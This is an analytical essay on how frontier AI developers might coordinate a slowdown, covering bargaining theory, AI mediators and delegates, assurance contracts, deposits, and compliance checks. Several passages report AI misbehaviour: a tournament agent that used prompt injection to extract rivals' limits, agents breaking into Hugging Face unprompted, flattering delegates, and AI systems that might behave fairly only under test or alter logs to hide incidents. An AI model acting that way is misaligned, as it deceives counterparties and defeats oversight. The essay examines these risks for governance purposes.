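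A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. The seller's best strategy is to ask for two-thirds of what the object is worth to it plus 1/4, and the buyer's is to offer two-thirds of what the object is worth to it plus 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.2 asks for about 0.38. A buyer who values it at 0.8 offers about 0.62, and they trade at 0.5. But a buyer who values it at 0.4 offers only 0.35, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of 0.3.

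To keep reports honest in this example, a mediator would have to turn away the second buyer even when it knew a good deal existed. If it relented, later users would expect the same and start exaggerating. An AI mediator running fixed code that both sides had inspected might stick to such a rule better than a person would. But the two parties could still meet again the next day, and if they expect to, the rule will deter exaggeration less.

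A cruder method does nearly as well. The mediator announces a price of 1/2, and the trade happens only if both sides accept. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that this gives an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of the maximum possible. Neither side can gain by lying, whatever the other does. For Alder and Birch, a neutral body could ask each of them, "Six weeks, yes or no?" This requires no sophisticated AI, and the answers reveal very little. It would fail if Birch needed seven weeks, so a more sophisticated mediator could still be useful, especially when the parties have several issues to trade against each other.

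The theorem describes a sale for money, so its percentages don't carry over to a delay, but its assumptions do suggest what would make honesty easier to secure. Outside money could help, though in the standard example an outsider would have to put in at least 1/6, as much as perfect trading is worth. A government could provide a similar incentive by offering computing power or contracts to companies that joined. Having many traders also helps, according to earlier work reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014), but there are only a handful of frontier developers. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* itself shows that fully efficient trade can be possible if people would pay more for the object when they are richer and their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

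Two other ways to avoid the theorem's result seem more useful for pacing. The theorem assumes that nobody can check the parties' claims. If an auditor confirmed when Alder's chips would arrive, Alder couldn't misstate the date while bargaining. The theorem also doesn't apply when the ranges don't overlap. If everyone knew that Alder would accept at least six weeks and that Birch would never need more than six, a proposal of six weeks would always succeed. Companies that thought a race was very dangerous would probably accept a wider range of terms, so lying would do less damage.

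### Trials with AI mediators

The best-known early trial tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Members privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it.

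In 75 groups, one extra member acted as a human mediator. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

The process also changed some minds. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions moved no closer together, so the mediation seems to have mattered. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the mediator may not need to be an AI.

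The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than minorities' average 29% share of members. When Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, they found some evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Views on Brexit, probably the question most like a dispute between entrenched rivals, didn't move at all.

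A later experiment tested a mediator in a staged quarrel. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller arguing about a basketball jersey with a customer played by an AI. Some disputes had a GPT-5 mediator, some had an untrained human mediator and some had no mediator.

The AI mediator calmed the sellers and suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators. Yet 47% of its disputes ended without a deal, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. There was weak evidence that the AI helped people find better deals when their priorities differed enough to allow a trade.

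AI also seems good at private interviews. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), either an AI or a professional mediator prepared each of 38 students for a dispute between roommates. The AI's average error in guessing what the students cared about was 36% smaller than the professional mediator's. Both groups ended up trusting their mediator more and feeling more confident that a good outcome was possible, but the experiment measured how prepared the students felt, not the deals they went on to make.

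### Trials with AI delegates

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of delegates, a tournament described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had the agents bargain with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by today's standards.

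Friendly agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. Pushy agents gained more from the deals they reached but created less combined value for the two sides. The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare thoroughly and keep its preparations secret. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more than most of its rivals.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tried the same idea with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and a separate agent then traded for each of them without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Such a mistake matters little in an office market,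 but an agent that negotiated a training delay on so little information could do serious harm.

### How far the results carry over

The people in the Habermas Machine study lost nothing by agreeing. A group can unanimously endorse a statement that AI companies should be careful because it obliges no one to do anything. Support may vanish once the statement requires something specific, such as a delay of a set number of weeks. Tessler and colleagues also warn that the machine can't check facts and needs participants who act in good faith. A company negotiating over its most valuable product has strong reasons not to act in good faith.

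Toy bargains also simplify what happens when talks fail. In the jersey dispute, both sides got zero points if they didn't agree. For an AI developer, failing to agree means racing, and the value of racing depends on how dangerous the race is and who would win. The parties may disagree about both, so a mediator can't find good terms by asking only about their preferences. It would also have to address their beliefs, perhaps by suggesting a shared safety test before they discuss delay.

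Results from two-party bargaining can also mislead when others are competing. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on isolated negotiations found far fewer partners once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. Training it against rivals solved that problem, but the agent then failed because its inputs in use didn't match those in training. Similarly, if a third developer kept training models, Alder and Birch might each withdraw from terms they had been willing to accept.

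Negotiations between states are even less like the experiments. A government's position comes from ministries that disagree, and a legislature may have to approve the result, so it's unclear whose wishes a delegate should represent. A facilitator might be more useful for helping one government decide what it wants than for mediating between two.

Human contact may also matter. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation gives people less chance to build relationships. Even if an AI could write a treaty faster, officials have good reason to meet, because they may one day have to phone each other about a runaway AI system.

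The parts most likely to carry over are mundane tasks such as interviewing many people at once, drafting text and noticing possible trades. A sensible first use would be helping technical staff from several companies design a common safety test, because they would need to share few secrets and would face little legal risk. There is still no good evidence that an AI mediator can settle a conflict between powerful organisations. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such tools work even in ordinary public debate.

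### Delegates that flatter or underperform

A delegate can fail its principal by agreeing with everything it hears. Bergen and Kraus found affirming remarks in 36.6% of their AI's messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. Students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). This difference is worrying, though the experiment was too small to prove that flattery hardens positions. When the researchers told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things, the share of messages with affirming remarks fell to 16.8%.

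That problem was easy to fix, and somebody was counting. In an AI company, a delegate could do more harm by assuring the chief executive that the company will win the race, since confidence about winning is one of the beliefs that can produce a deadlock. Executives could write down their limits and their estimated chance of winning before they brief the delegate, then check later whether either has hardened without good reason.

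People can be represented by a weaker AI negotiator without noticing. Anthropic secretly ran its market, in which AI agents traded for people, several times with different models. Claude Opus 4.5 got about $2.70 more than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 when selling the same item and paid about $2.50 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while in another run Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

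Asking principals whether they are satisfied won't reveal whether a weaker AI delegate got them worse terms. A better check is to give the same instructions to several models in practice negotiations and compare the results. Differences between models could matter a great deal in negotiations between states. A country with weaker AI would have reason to expect worse terms if AI delegates negotiated, and might insist on human negotiators or a fixed yes-or-no proposal.

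### Manipulation and leaks

The agent that claimed the most value in the tournament cheated by using prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever a rival then offered less than it had revealed it could, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It didn't win overall because Vaccaro and colleagues included the other side's satisfaction in the score, and its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the contest. A company bargaining once over a decisive lead might not care how satisfied the other side is.

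A company whose AI delegate is leaking its secret limit might notice that its rival's offers keep landing just inside that limit. By then the rival already knows the limit, so preventing leaks matters more than detecting them. One cautious arrangement would be to tell the limit only to a human, who answers yes or no to each proposal. The delegate then couldn't reveal the limit, but it also couldn't search as well for good terms.

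The mediator is a more tempting target because it holds every party's secrets. Restricting the parties to numbers and fixed choices would make hidden commands harder to send, but it would also prevent them from explaining themselves. The mediator also needs protection from ordinary hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, so a developer's agents might be able to break into a mediator.

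Companies that negotiate in secret could use the same channel to fix prices, so an outside authority may need access to the records. That access would create another way for the secrets to leak.

### A mediator that one side built

The companies that might agree to slow down also make the most capable AI models, so the best available mediator may well be a model made by one of the parties. It could favour its maker without lying, for example by always proposing six weeks instead of seven when its maker prefers the shorter period. Each offer would look reasonable to the other company.

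Even a neutral owner can distort a negotiation if it has interests of its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who wants to profit from the traders. In the standard example, their formulas imply that this broker would allow a trade only when the gap between the traders' values was at least 1/2. This would halve the total possible gain, and the broker would keep half of what remained. A mediator for AI companies might want something other than money, such as a reputation for closing deals, which would tempt it to push the parties into vague terms.

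The simplest test for bias is to give the mediator the same case twice, swapping Alder's and Birch's positions the second time, and see whether the proposal favours the same company both times. Removing the names would help less than it seems, because a model could probably recognise its maker from the details. A mediator could also behave fairly in tests and unfairly in the real negotiation, so passing wouldn't prove that it was neutral.

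Forethought suggests that a trusted third party run the mediator or, when the stakes are higher, that the mediator use transparent code with cryptographic security. Inspecting the code wouldn't rule out a hidden preference, because much of a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can yet read well enough to detect one. The companies could instead each bring a mediator they trust and give both mediators the same information. If one proposed six weeks and the other seven, the companies would have little left to negotiate. If the proposals were far apart, the companies would know not to rely on either. But in both cases, each company would have shown its secrets to a mediator that its rival chose.

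## Making promises conditional and binding

Suppose a mediator finds a pause that suits Alder, Birch and two other developers, Cedar and Dogwood. A joint pause is worth 3 to each of them and a race is worth 0. A developer that pauses alone gets −5, because its rivals pull ahead, and one that races while the others pause gets 4.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so all four will race unless something changes. Each developer fears that if it pauses while the others race, it will get −5 instead of 0. It is also tempted to race while the others pause, because it would get 4 instead of 3. Developers can remove the fear fairly easily by making their promises conditional, but the temptation is harder to remove.

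### Assurance contracts

In an assurance contract, each developer promises to pause only if the other three promise the same. If Dogwood refuses to sign, nobody has to pause and all four get 0. Alder can therefore sign without risking the −5.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the idea with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. Someone who helps while the others stay home wastes effort worth 100. If the others build the dike, he gets 950 by staying home and 900 by helping. Even people who would never take advantage of their neighbours might stay home, because they don't know whether anyone else will come. The mayor can remove that worry by starting work only if enough people turn up. If the mayor requires everyone to turn up, no one gains by staying home either, because the dike won't be built without them.

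Requiring all four developers to sign has the same advantage, but it also gives each of them a veto. A contract that needs only three signatures could take effect despite one refusal, but then each developer would like to be the one that refuses. In Tabarrok's model, exactly as many people sign as the contract needs, and the rest benefit without contributing. One refusal might be tolerable if the developer that refuses is far behind.

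Even a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs can fail because nobody expects the others to sign. Suppose signing costs each developer 1 in legal fees and exposure to lawsuits. Alder will sign only if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other three will sign too. If all four developers put that chance at 20%, nobody signs, although they all want the pause.

### Paying developers to sign

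Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who would pay $80 towards a project worth $100 to him. If the project goes ahead, he gains $20. If it doesn't, he pays nothing and collects the bonus. As long as the project can't succeed without him, donating is better for him whatever the others do.

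For the four developers, a bonus slightly above 1 would cover the cost of signing, so Alder would gain by signing even if it knew the others would refuse. A government or foundation could offer the bonus. It would pay nothing if all four developers signed, and at most three bonuses, if one refused.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested such bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars towards a project. Members knew what the project was worth to them but not to the others, and its combined value to the group averaged about 600. Everyone got their money back if the pledges fell short.

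| Bonus if the project failed | Projects that reached the target | Average shortfall of those that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of any pledge | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but the early bonus also cost less to run. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly tended to give up. By halfway, the average group had 234 of the 300 with the early bonus and 164 with no bonus. A funder that wanted a pause might therefore offer its bonus only to developers that signed by an early date.

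Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work in the laboratory, and this experiment supports that claim. But the experimenters held the students' money, so nobody could pledge and then fail to pay, whereas a developer can sign an agreement to pause and then train a model in secret.

The bonus also works less well when people don't know how much the others want the project. In one version of Tabarrok's model, the value people place on the project is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts probably can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the result above some minimum. Only a few developers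 would need to sign a pause, but a funder would still have to guess how much each of them wants one.

A bonus would also make signatures less informative. A developer that preferred to race could sign just to collect the money if it expected Dogwood to refuse. The four could also arrange for Dogwood to refuse and then split the other three bonuses. Paying no more than the cost of signing would limit both problems.

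### What developers have offered so far

Anthropic has come closest to making a conditional offer. It wrote in its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, quoted by Lawfare, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided its leading rivals did the same and could prove it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic added that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

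OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before Anthropic's essay, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than companies acting alone (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, Axios reported.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society, according to the LessWrong essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he and Amodei both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. The Trump administration objected that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone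 to slow the AI race* (2026).

| Who | Position | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expects that it would slow or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Which developers, for how long, and what counts as proof |
| OpenAI | May have to pace development | Governments set the rules | Whether it would pause if its rivals agreed to |
| Hassabis | A slightly slower pace might be better | Coordination or regulation | How much slower |
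| Trump administration | America can't pause | None offered, though its reason is that China won't | Whether it would agree if China did |

None of these is an assurance contract. Anthropic's sentence is a prediction about its own behaviour, so the company would not break a promise by acting differently. To make it a contract, Anthropic would have to name the developers that must sign, the work they would stop, the evidence they would accept and the date the offer expires. With legal protection, Anthropic could sign first and leave the contract open for the others. It would give up little by doing so, and the public could see which developers refused.

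A signed offer would also address some of the suspicion about Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) noted that the June essay came a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to stir up hype. Signing wouldn't rule that out, but it would commit Anthropic to more than an essay does.

### Deposits

An assurance contract makes signing safe, but a developer that has signed can still gain by cheating. Racing secretly while the others pause is worth 4, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. One remedy is for each developer to give a neutral party a deposit F, which the developer forfeits if it breaks the pause.

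If the chance of catching a cheat is p, cheating is worth 4 − pF on average. A developer does at least as well by keeping its promise when 3 ≥ 4 − pF, which simplifies to pF ≥ 1. If p is 1/2, F has to be at least 2.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest deposit that works |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |

These deposits could be enormous. If cheating would gain a developer $100 billion and the chance of catching it were 50%, each developer would have to put up $200 billion. For comparison, Fortune reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026. A developer could instead pledge its own shares, which would become more valuable if it cheated and won. But if winning that way would raise the company's value by a third, the developer would have to pledge half the company at the same odds, since a 50% chance of losing half would cancel the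 expected gain.

The table assumes that a developer that cheats keeps its gain even after the others catch it. If they catch it early enough to start racing again, it gets 0 instead of 4. If the chance of catching it in time is p, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) before any deposit, so a 25% chance is enough to deter cheating without one. Deposits therefore matter most when the evidence is likely to arrive late. They are weakest against a developer that expects to win decisively, because it may not care about the money once it has won.

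A deposit creates a risk for honest developers as well. Suppose that, with probability e, the neutral party punishes a developer that kept its promise. Keeping the promise is then worth 3 − eF, and the deposit F has to satisfy (p − e)F ≥ 1. If p is 50% and e is 10%, a deposit of 2.5 is enough, and keeping the promise is still worth 2.75. If e is 40%, the deposit has to be at least 10, and nobody would sign because keeping the promise would be worth −1 at most, while racing is worth 0.

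Developers could reduce the amount at stake by starting small. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum gap between a developer's frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. If a developer cheats, the others shorten their gaps. A developer should gain less from cheating on one small step than on a long pause, so a smaller deposit would deter it. But this wouldn't hold if one step gave a developer enough time for a breakthrough. A limit on releases also wouldn't stop a developer from training a model and using it internally.

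### AI arbitration

Somebody has to decide whether a developer has broken the pause. Suppose an auditor finds that Birch's largest computing cluster was unusually busy for two weeks, and Birch claims it was serving customers. A lawsuit could take years to settle this, and the race might be over by then.

Forethought sketches an AI arbitrator that might settle disputes in days. It would read the contract at the start and confirm its interpretation with the parties, so the developers would have to agree on what counts as "training" before a dispute arose. In a dispute, it would collect records and messages, interview each side and simulate a debate between reasonable positions. It would publish its reasoning and could release or forfeit a deposit automatically. A party that disagreed could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, a larger one to involve human auditors, and finally go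 to court.

Some of these details suit everyday commerce better than an AI race. Forethought suggests adding a small penalty when a party submits evidence that is very likely to be fraudulent. A developer that could gain an enormous lead by faking its records would willingly pay a small penalty, so a pause agreement should treat fake records as a breach and require the developer to forfeit its whole deposit.

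Automatic payment also seems unwise when billions of dollars depend on the ruling. Forethought thinks that AI may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, and that it can't yet deal with conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. Birch's case is of that kind. It would be safer to let the AI arbitrator freeze the deposit immediately, then give human arbitrators a few weeks to decide whether it should be forfeited.

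Forethought also suggests testing AI arbitration alongside human arbitration, with only the human ruling binding. This would provide an estimate of e in the arithmetic above, the rate at which the AI would punish innocent parties. Nobody should set the deposits without that estimate.

### Promises that a dangerous result sets off

An if-then commitment takes effect when a specified event happens, rather than when others sign. For example, a company might promise to pause if its model can help an amateur build a biological weapon. If only one company makes such a promise, it has a reason not to look very hard for the danger, because finding it would mean pausing alone.

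Under Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, one developer's failed test makes the others pause too, so a developer that reports a failure doesn't fall behind the companies that pause with it. But a developer in last place might welcome a failed test, or even arrange one, because it would hold up the leaders. An independent evaluator should therefore confirm the failure before anyone else has to stop.

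The four versions of the scheme differ in how well they bind developers as well as in their legal risk.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Fear of pausing alone (−5) | Temptation to race (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Reputation | Remains | Remains |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | Damages or deposits | Goes away once all have signed | Shrinks, if a court would enforce the contract |
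| Each developer signs with the same auditor | Penalties in the auditor's contracts | Goes away once all have signed | Shrinks, if the penalties are large enough |
| A law requires the pause | Fines and court orders | Goes away among companies the law covers | Shrinks as fines and the chance of detection grow |

The auditor version looks best if no law is coming. It has one body confirm failures and hold deposits, and it carries less antitrust risk than a direct contract. It still would not constrain a developer that never signed.

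OpenAI's 2018 Charter contained a more unusual if-then commitment. OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and was close to being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

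If rivals believed such a promise, it could make a close race much safer. The leader would have less reason to skimp on safety, because the runner-up would be about to join it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, at the time when it had the most to lose, and it would face no penalty for saying no. An outside panel could judge whether the condition had been met, but OpenAI and its investors would still need a reason to accept the panel's decision.

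### Sharing the prize

A share of the winner's gains could give them that reason. One way to share them is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, a developer promises in advance to give away a large part of any profits that reach an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's economic output.

The clause halves the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. If every developer gives away half its gains, cheating yields 2 instead of 4, and a joint pause yields 1.5 instead of 3. Cheating still yields more, but the difference falls from 1 to 0.5, so at a 50% chance of detection a deposit of 1 would be enough instead of 2.

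Payments between the developers would do more. Suppose each paid a quarter of its gains to the other three. In a joint pause the payments would cancel out and everyone would still have 3. A developer that cheated would pay 1 out of its 4 and end up no better off than if it had kept its promise. However, competition authorities would probably object to rivals pooling their profits, and neither kind of sharing helps much if the prize is power rather than money. The developers would also need a way to make the winner pay after it had won.

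In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries share the technology itself. A leading American developer would merge with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into the merged laboratory. The laboratory would train one model and adapt it into a version for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with the best model but few chips would still be weak.

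Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing advanced AI to an agreement like those for nuclear disarmament. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and economic growth it could bring. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could easily let its rival catch up. However, either country might promise to share its best model and then hand over a worse one. This problem would not arise if their joint laboratory really were the best in the world, because both countries would already have the best model.

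That last condition is the weak point. Either country could use what its researchers learned there to build something better in secret, so each would still have to check the other for hidden projects. An equal split of computing power would also eliminate America's advantage in chips, which Amodei, for one, wants to widen. Goldstein and Salib write that the only downside of peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but a government that thinks it is winning may value that shot highly. It would also have to trust its rival with much of its best research from the start.

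Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse a less demanding bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons.

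If the leader instead offered to pay the laggard to stay out, the laggard would refuse, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten to race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that the pact can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

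When the prize is large, they also find that the pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. An example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and each side loses 1 by racing. Under the pact, the leader is sure to win but gives up 2 by sharing its knowledge, and the laggard gains 3 from that knowledge.

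| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader: pact or race | Laggard: pact or race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (small gap) | 8 or 4 | 3 or 4 | The laggard races |
| 25% (medium gap) | 8 or 6.5 | 3 or 1.5 | Both keep the pact |
| 5% (large gap) | 8 or 8.5 | 3 or −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

With these numbers, the pact holds when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 40%. If winning were worth 20, the range would fall to 5–20%, so the laggard would have to be further behind before it accepted the pact.

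It is hard to say whether America and China are in the right range. AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month American lead might suggest a medium gap, but recursive self-improvement could widen it quickly, and the leader would then have little reason to keep sharing. The two governments may also disagree about the laggard's chances, and a laggard that overestimates its chances will race. The pact would remove one of the leader's reasons to hurry but wouldn't slow it directly, so the leader would still have to choose to spend the extra time on safety.

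### How Anthropic's pause pledge lapsed

The best-known if-then commitment in AI ended because Anthropic, the company that made it, changed its mind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It replaced the policy and dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026.

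Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models came out before such studies could finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

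Anthropic also said that the American government had moved slowly on safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

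Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

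These are good reasons to think that a company loses out by pausing alone, and they fit the −5 in the example fairly well. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and if a company withdraws a pledge once it sees what it would lose by keeping it, rivals have little reason to rely on the next one. The old policy did achieve something while Anthropic could follow it without giving up too much. Anthropic credits the policy with the stronger safeguards the company introduced in May 2025, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

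Anthropic retained some conditional promises. Under the July 2026 version, they apply once it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

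This leaves out a close race against at least one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. A single careless competitor releases it from the promise to match the others, much as a single refusal cancels an assurance contract.

Anthropic can also change the policy again. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down because of the old one could have no warning. A pledge meant to reassure rivals should require notice longer than the breakout time, so that they could respond before the pledge ended. The pledge could also require the company to forfeit a deposit if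 it withdrew early.

Anthropic is still free to pause on its own, but other developers can't count on it to do so. Anthropic also can't easily use the conditional promise it retained, because that requires strong evidence of how safe its competitors' most advanced models are, and much of that evidence is inside those companies.

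## Checking compliance inside a company

Outsiders rarely know when a company has started training its next model or what its staff do with unreleased models. A developer that slows down only if its rivals do too needs someone it trusts to look inside those rivals. The main candidates so far are embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. By mid-October 2026, six of them were working at Anthropic.

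### What an evaluator would need to see

Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days before a new model helps build its successor. To confirm that the company kept this promise, an evaluator would need to see training plans and computing cluster logs to learn that the new model exists and when its training finished. The evaluator would also need records of who used the model during those 14 days and for what. Researchers could have run the same model under another name, so reviewing code changes and interviewing staff in private would help.

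Codenames can make it hard for outsiders to check a company's records. METR, the nonprofit that supplied the six evaluators, also ran a separate study of Anthropic's research in 2026, in which it learned of three unreleased models. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the codenames Anthropic shared with it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR understands that the models have different codenames inside the company. Someone who knows a model only as Model 3 would struggle to find it in the compute logs without the company's help.

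Training plans are most useful for checking a promised delay if they were written before the promise. When Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January, a plan from October would have shown whether the run had really been scheduled for November. If the run was already scheduled for January, the company gave up nothing by promising to wait.

Compute logs have to account for nearly every chip-hour. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the 2.16 billion the company has over 90 days. An evaluator who attributed an unexplained 5% of chip-hours to ordinary waste would miss the run.

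Test summaries aren't enough either, because a company could report scores from an earlier version of the model. The evaluator should rerun some tests on the final version. Incident reports can be wrong even when the company is honest, because an AI agent may have deleted the evidence of what it did. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

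| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How a company could fake it, or an evaluator miss the truth |
|---|---|---|
| "We haven't started our next training run" | Dated plans, compute logs, private interviews | The company calls the run an experiment, or splits it into smaller ones |
| "We stayed under the compute cap" | Logs that match chip inventories and power bills | The run uses rented chips that appear in no inventory |
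| "Most of our compute serves customers" | Bills and samples of customer traffic | The "customer" is an affiliate, or the evaluator can't see customer data |
| "The new model hasn't helped build its successor" | Access permissions, records of internal use, code changes | Staff use it under another name, or through a tool the evaluator doesn't know about |
| "The model passed its safety tests" | Full transcripts, and tests the evaluator reruns | The company trained the model on the tests, or the model recognises that it is in one |
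| "We spent the delay on safety" | Project records and staff time | Managers relabel capability research as safety work |
| "We reported every serious incident" | Raw security alerts, accounts from staff and outside victims | Nobody noticed the incident, or an AI system altered the logs |

### What inside access has uncovered

METR's study of Anthropic's research shows what an outsider can learn this way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

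The finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed depended on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. A pacing agreement that relied on public releases could miss similar acceleration.

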